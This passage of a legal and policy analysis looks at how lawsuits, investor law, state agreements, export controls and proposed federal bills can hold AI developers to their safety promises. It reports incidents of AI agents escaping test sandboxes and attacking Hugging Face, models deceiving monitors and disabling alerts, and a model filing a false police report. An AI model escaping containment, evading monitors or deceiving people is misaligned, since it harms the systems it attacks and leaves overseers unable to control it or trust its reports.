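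On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. These records would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, which is the evidence a deception case needs. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify.

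These demands are the latest publicly known step. They come before any decision to sue, and the FTC could still close the investigation without bringing a case. Politics may influence that decision. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

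State officials have moved faster. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, over the attack on Hugging Face. The state relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, as Lecher explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with the public at large.

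The deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about its tests. The Attorney General of California alleges that the company misled customers and the public by giving assurances that

- it monitored its models robustly;
- its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models, were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage;
- it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

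California argues that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during tests, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and continued despite evidence that its security was too weak. OpenAI's account of the incident supports some of this, since one of its teams noticed unusual activity in May.

To show deception, the state also has to establish exactly what OpenAI said and how a reasonable person would have understood it. OpenAI has some basis for defending a claim of "robust" monitoring, because it did have monitors and one of them eventually raised an alert. An assurance of constant oversight would be much harder to defend, if OpenAI gave it in anything like those words. OpenAI could also argue that people choosing a chatbot don't care how the company runs research experiments. That argument is weaker for businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems, because they have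 good reason to care whether the company can control them.

#### Why SB 53 is in the background

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. California is seeking the older Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 could still support the case, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But California officials had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident.

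The older law has an advantage for the state because a deception claim can rest on any public document. In the dispute over missing risk tiers, OpenAI could argue about which of its documents SB 53 made binding. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If customers would have taken that description as a statement of what OpenAI was doing, it doesn't matter whether the Preparedness Framework is also the company's legal framework.

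#### What the state wants

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". An order to test such models only in properly sealed environments would probably do more for safety than the money.

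The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Californian courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce large totals. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, they counted each of Johnson & Johnson's deceptive communications separately, under this law and a related ban on false advertising. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022, six years after the state sued.

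The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. California has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. OpenAI can reply that the attack damaged one company and that Hugging Face stopped it within days. California argues that the danger continues and extends to any computer connected to the internet. If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger. But nuisance cases can be slow. Local governments in California began suing lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

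#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It cited the reports it has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new procedure for identifying misaligned behaviour. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Other companies' agents have broken into real systems, which is a good reason for rules that cover the whole industry but a weak answer to a deception claim. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight and they weren't, its competitors' failures don't make the statement true. The later improvements are more relevant to what the court should order now than to whether OpenAI misled people before July.

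The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of replying with blog posts, some other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A judge can now order OpenAI to produce relevant records, which the Midas Project had no power to do.

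Bonta sued about four months after the attack. That is quick for a case this complex, but a final judgment could still take years.

#### Private suits under the same law

Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone suffered such a loss. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet the loss requirement by showing it spent its own resources responding to the conduct.

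Four non-profits, including Public Citizen, are now suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that run xAI's business under unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they describe incidents such as an Anthropic model making a false report to the Philadelphia police, and ask only for an injunction. Their suit partly answers OpenAI's objection about being singled out, but they will have to establish their right to sue before a court considers whether the companies' testing was unfair.

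### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under consumer protection laws. By Boone's count, at least eight states were suing OpenAI before California did. The states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children, given adults dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI presented it as safe. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

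These states can show more easily than California that a misleading statement was material. Parents deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT care whether it is safe for children, so a misleading assurance on that point is almost certainly material, while California has to connect statements about research tests to choices that customers made. But "safe" is a vague word, and OpenAI can say that no reasonable person takes it to mean that a chatbot will never give a bad answer. California has a more specific claim to check, because it can compare what OpenAI said about monitoring with records of what it monitored.

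The allegation about children is strongest if OpenAI knew of specific dangers and did not disclose them. Kentucky took this approach in its suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, Kentucky alleged that the company called its service safe for minors without disclosing that its chatbots could assure children that the bots were real.

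Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC reports that Florida also wants limits on how OpenAI collects children's data. Suing Altman personally gives executives more reason to worry about penalties, since they might otherwise treat a fine as the company's problem.

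Such suits matter to users because several states can act even if the FTC doesn't. They could also leave OpenAI subject to different orders from different courts. Companies often respond by settling with many states at once and accepting one set of rules, which can be better for everyone than eight separate trials.

### Safety statements to investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so many more people can now sue if the company misleads them about safety. US securities law prohibits false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also applies to private companies such as OpenAI when they sell shares, but a listed company has many more shareholders, and its share price shows how they react to news.

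An investor who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that Anthropic knew it was false. The investor must be able to trace the shares to that offering and generally has no damages while the shares are worth more than the offering price. The investor must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and no later than three years after the offering.

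Investors can also sue over later statements, including blog posts and interviews. In those cases they must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without proving that investors lost money.

On 30 November, for example, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining. If it had already been secretly training the model, people who bought shares on the news would have a plausible complaint. To recover anything, they would have to show that the share price fell when the truth emerged, but it could rise instead, because investors might welcome an earlier model. Securities law aims to protect shareholders from losing money rather than to protect the public from a dangerous model.

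A sincere plan that later changed would be even harder to challenge. Federal law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, though not statements made in an initial public offering. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in offering documents can be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. If Marlow's developer expressed that belief after its own safety team had advised against the release, investors could argue that it should have disclosed the advice.

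The Boeing case shows that safety statements can lead to securities penalties. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company assured the public that the plane was safe. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that part of the flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC acted nearly four years after the first misleading statement, and by then a second 737 MAX had crashed.

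Private suits are often slower, and investors usually can't demand internal documents until a judge decides their case is strong enough to continue. An attorney general with subpoena power can look for evidence before suing.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

A regulator can also turn a promise into an obligation by making a company sign it. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware an unusual opportunity to do this, because OpenAI had started as a charity and both officials had powers over how it used its charitable assets. The California attorney general's office investigated and negotiated for about a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Neither official could have demanded the same terms from Google, which did not start as a charity.

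OpenAI and California signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Delaware set out its terms in a separate statement saying that it did not object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions across the two documents. The main ones for safety are:

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests |
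| Control by the Foundation | The non-profit appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and can require safeguards, up to halting a release |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, may not sit on the company's board |
| Notice to the state | The attorneys general receive advance warning of major changes in governance |

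OpenAI also agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and to stay in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the terms on separate directors and notice, and a legal summary on Mondaq covers the Foundation's control of the board.

The duty to consider only the mission goes further than anything in SB 53. OpenAI's directors would break the agreement if they approved a risky model for the revenue, even if the release met every threshold in the company's framework. But they could say that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, or that humanity would be worse off if a less careful competitor took the lead. An attorney general would struggle to disprove this without minutes or messages showing what they discussed. The term on separate directors is much easier to check, because anyone can compare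 two lists of names.

The Safety and Security Committee could stop a dangerous release more quickly than any court, so its independence is important. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, so a decision that lowered OpenAI's value would also cost the Foundation money. Requiring two separate directors helps, but the two boards can still share most of their members.

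California can enforce the memorandum as a party to it, and Delaware can act under its own statement and its powers over non-profits. Either state would have to show that OpenAI broke a term, and would normally ask a court to order the company to comply. Users and campaign groups have no right to enforce the terms and can only urge the officials to act. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued on different grounds, alleging that the company took his money and then abandoned its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the case because he had waited too long, ArcaMax reports.

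California did not cite the memorandum on the title page of its November complaint, perhaps because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek penalties, while the memorandum mainly concerns how OpenAI's directors make decisions. The agreements also provide for regular meetings with OpenAI's board and senior staff. These may still be useful, since officials can ask questions there long before they have grounds to sue.

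### Choosing between the routes

An official or customer who thinks Marlow's developer has broken its promise could face very different hurdles under each law:

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Remedy | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | The company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material | An order, with fines mainly for breaking it later | Months or years for an order, and longer for a fine |
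| State consumer law | Attorneys general, and in California also some local prosecutors and people who lost money or property | Usually much the same as under the FTC Act | Orders and penalties, and sometimes damages or lost profits | Months to file, often years to finish |
| Public nuisance | Mainly state and local governments | The conduct seriously and unreasonably interfered with a public right | An order to remove the danger or pay for doing so | Years, and sometimes decades |
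| Securities law | Investors and the SEC | The company misled investors about something important, and in many cases did so knowingly or recklessly | Damages for investors, or penalties and orders for the SEC | Often several years |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator that made it | The company broke a term | Usually an order to comply | Long to negotiate, but potentially quick to enforce if the breach is clear |

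None of these routes is likely to stop a release that is a week away unless a judge grants an emergency order. Judges rarely do so without strong evidence of imminent harm, and the company holds most of that evidence. General law is better suited to imposing consequences on a company for a false statement and changing what it does with its next model.

### Would companies simply promise less?

Like SB 53's penalties, lawsuits over broken promises could push companies towards vaguer promises, or none at all. The history of privacy policies partly supports this objection. After the FTC began to enforce them, companies kept publishing them, but many filled them with phrases such as "we may share". Many companies publish a policy because statutes require one, starting with a Californian law that took effect in 2004. Deception law alone will probably push AI companies from firm safety promises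 towards hedged aims, and only a statute or a contract can reverse that shift.

The objection is much weaker for claims about the past. Marlow's developer doesn't have to promise less to avoid liability for saying that two organisations tested the model, as long as the claim is true. The public loses nothing of value if the threat of a lawsuit stops a company from publishing a false claim about testing. Even for promises about the future, a company can usually protect itself by announcing a change before it acts, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Deception law mainly punishes companies that change course and let people go on believing the old promise.

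A company that stays silent about its safety practices still faces some legal risk. California could have brought its nuisance claim even if OpenAI had said nothing about its tests. Even without a false statement, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

Lawsuits may discourage voluntary disclosure more than they discourage promises. In the suit against OpenAI, Bonta cited the company's October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, along with its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Outsiders learned of these problems because OpenAI published them. Another company might keep similar findings to itself.

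Officials can reduce this risk by basing their cases on the earlier assurance and giving credit for the later admission. If OpenAI told customers that its monitoring was robust when it had reason to know otherwise, the state should bring a case over that statement. Lower penalties for companies that discover a problem and promptly correct what they have said would give others a reason to do the same. Courts already have some discretion over penalties, and legislators could add a good-faith defence like SB 53's. The defence should not cover a company that finds out its statement was wrong and leaves it online.

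## Making release or sales depend on compliance

Lawsuits usually come too late to stop a release. A government can act sooner if companies need its permission to release a model or must meet its terms before selling to certain customers. In the United States, for example, drug companies can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

Such a condition also reduces what a company can gain by cheating. Marlow's developer could profit from skipping its outside tests as long as the delay from testing would cost more than the fine. If it couldn't release the model without the tests, it would gain nothing by skipping them.

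### Blocking a release compared with punishing it later

Blocking a model is much faster than suing its developer. When the federal government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the public lost access the same day, whereas California's suit against OpenAI could take years.

Officials deciding before release have weaker evidence, though, than a court examining an incident that has already happened. They have to predict what a model will do from tests that may miss its abilities or its faults, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. An ambiguous result keeps Marlow off the market if its developer must show that the model is safe, but allows its release if the government must show that it is dangerous.

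Blocking is also easier to abuse. A successful appeal can recover a fine, but not the weeks of sales, and perhaps the lead over competitors, that a company loses while its release is blocked. Officials who control releases could use the threat of a block to demand things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any such choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

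### What the US government did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024. The government wanted more access after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access. Developers would give the government their models up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

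The framework was supposed to be voluntary, and the order disclaimed any power to require licences. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to apply export controls to Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. The operator of a public service cannot easily tell which users are foreign, and LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that the controls in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

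A report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently prompted the action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government had done no formal testing and had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. The danger may still have been real. But the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and without a published finding, outsiders could not tell how much that dispute had influenced the decision.

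On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this, and Altman said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said officials were also choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. OpenAI may have been formally free to refuse, but it had good reason to treat the request as an order because a competitor had just lost its best models.

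#### Standards and appeals

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that officials test a model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, then share the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Only a small group of people knows which models the system covers, who may read its terms, or whether a participating company can still share models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release.

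The framework has no public appeal procedure. A company facing export controls has little more protection, because the main export-control statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on court review. The company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a 19-day ban could easily end before a court ruled.

Adam Conner had made a fuller case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but objects to using that power in secret. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company while approving a competitor in which the president's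 family had invested. Conner wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president. The Center for American Progress is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the order as a licensing system in practice.

Even as a safety measure, the system has large gaps. The known tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, and the framework leaves out open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a policy adviser says the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A month's review of a stronger American model can give defenders a head start, but it doesn't stop attackers from using a weaker model they can already download.

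#### The autumn accord

In the autumn, President Trump added a self-regulatory framework, which includes the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies report and fix incidents.

In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (June 2026), BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulatory schemes for other industries, offers a useful way to judge such arrangements. Letting officials look at a model helps them understand it, but accountability also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. An accord could provide these if the signatories appointed an independent body and let it publish its findings. But the government would still need a law, such as those on deception or export controls, to act against a signatory that broke its word.

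### Three proposals for a legal system

Congress could replace this arrangement with published rules. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Anthropic had been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had earlier proposed that governments license private regulators.

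The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and on two accounts of Anthropic's draft: Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can block a release | Does state law survive? |
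|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2026 | Federal officials, in secret | Federal agencies | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Yes |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Congress, with no power for the Commerce Department to add standards | Evaluators who certify themselves and register | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Mostly not, for frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, through public rules | Yearly auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Mostly not, for frontier safety |
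| Hadfield and Clark | The government sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods | Licensed private regulators | Depends on the powers the law gives regulators | Not settled by the proposal |

#### Setting the standard and checking it

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed private regulator, which would write detailed rules and check that the company followed them. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the required results. The government would test whether each regulator succeeded and cancel the licences of those that didn't.

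Private regulators could hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency, but they might compete by being lenient. The threat of losing their licence is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the government can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one before a disaster happens.

Anthropic's draft leaves out the licence. It would also let evaluators take payment from the companies they check, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But only Congress could strengthen the draft's standards later, which is a serious weakness when companies revise their own safety frameworks several times a year.

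The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

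The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much looser than a fixed limit on risk. Marlow's developer could argue that faster medical research justified a considerable chance of disaster, and two competent verifiers might disagree about whether it did. There would also be very few companies of this size, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

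The bill fixes a weakness in SB 53 by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising almost nothing. As in California, a company could still wait up to 30 days after changing its framework to explain the change. The department could raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation. Anthropic's draft starts at 10^25 operations, with a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

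#### Blocking a dangerous model

Both bills would let a company release a model unless the government stepped in. To step in, the government would have to point to an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by much the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in SB 53.

Suppose officials learn that Marlow may be helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it the same day on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if there was no time. That order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It would get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after a new finding.

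To halt a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and could halt the model for 45 days. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider how the order might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

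Anthropic's draft would make an urgent case slower and harder to win, though the company understandably wants a judge involved after what happened in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says that the company wrote the draft because policymakers wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft leaves out some measures Anthropic would like to become law (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

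Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a preliminary order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A 19-day ban like the one in June could therefore begin and end without ordinary court review. The company would at least get written reasons, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second preliminary order on the same facts. Congress could improve on this by letting the Secretary stop a model at once but requiring a judge to review the order within about a week.

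The FRONTIER Act would also stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy or a smaller security threat. The company would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

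A company that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $10 million a day, only about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The stronger deterrents are a court order and, for anyone who deliberately breaks the emergency order, up to ten years in prison.

#### What would happen to state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer impose their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo safety audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although the bill refers to "new" obligations. The bill would probably override California's AB 1 too. The July bill's section on state law has no end date. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have overridden state law for only three years, according to Roll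 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In return, state attorneys general could request companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The federal definition of a critical safety incident also includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so a company would probably have to report something like the Hugging Face attack. However, companies would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, while the bill does not delay the override. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules for a period before the federal ones applied.

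General laws would still apply, including those California is using against OpenAI. Anthropic's draft goes further and would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted existing state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

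The case for a single federal law is that a company cannot easily build a different Marlow for each state. But so far the only American laws that require safety frameworks are state laws, and Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Overriding state laws makes sense only if the federal replacement is at least as strong and somebody can update it.

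### Government contracts and insurance

A government can also refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its terms. For example, a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" requires federal contracts for language models to include standards on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those standards, the supplier must pay to remove the model. Contracts could require outside safety testing in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so California could refuse to buy untested models even if it could no longer require every developer to test them.

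But buyers can also push for weaker limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Redline Desk (2026), a legal news briefing, reports that the design company Figma warned investors that the label threatened its ability to sell products containing Claude. A government's purchasing decision can therefore cause an AI company to lose customers outside government too.

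Insurers could in principle refuse to cover a company that skipped its tests, or charge it more, but so far some have moved towards excluding AI altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion in January 2026 for injury and damage arising from generative AI. A blanket exclusion gives Marlow's developer no reason to improve its safeguards, because it would be uninsured either way. Insurance could hold up a release only if the law or major customers required cover and insurers knew enough about the risks to tell careful companies from careless ones.
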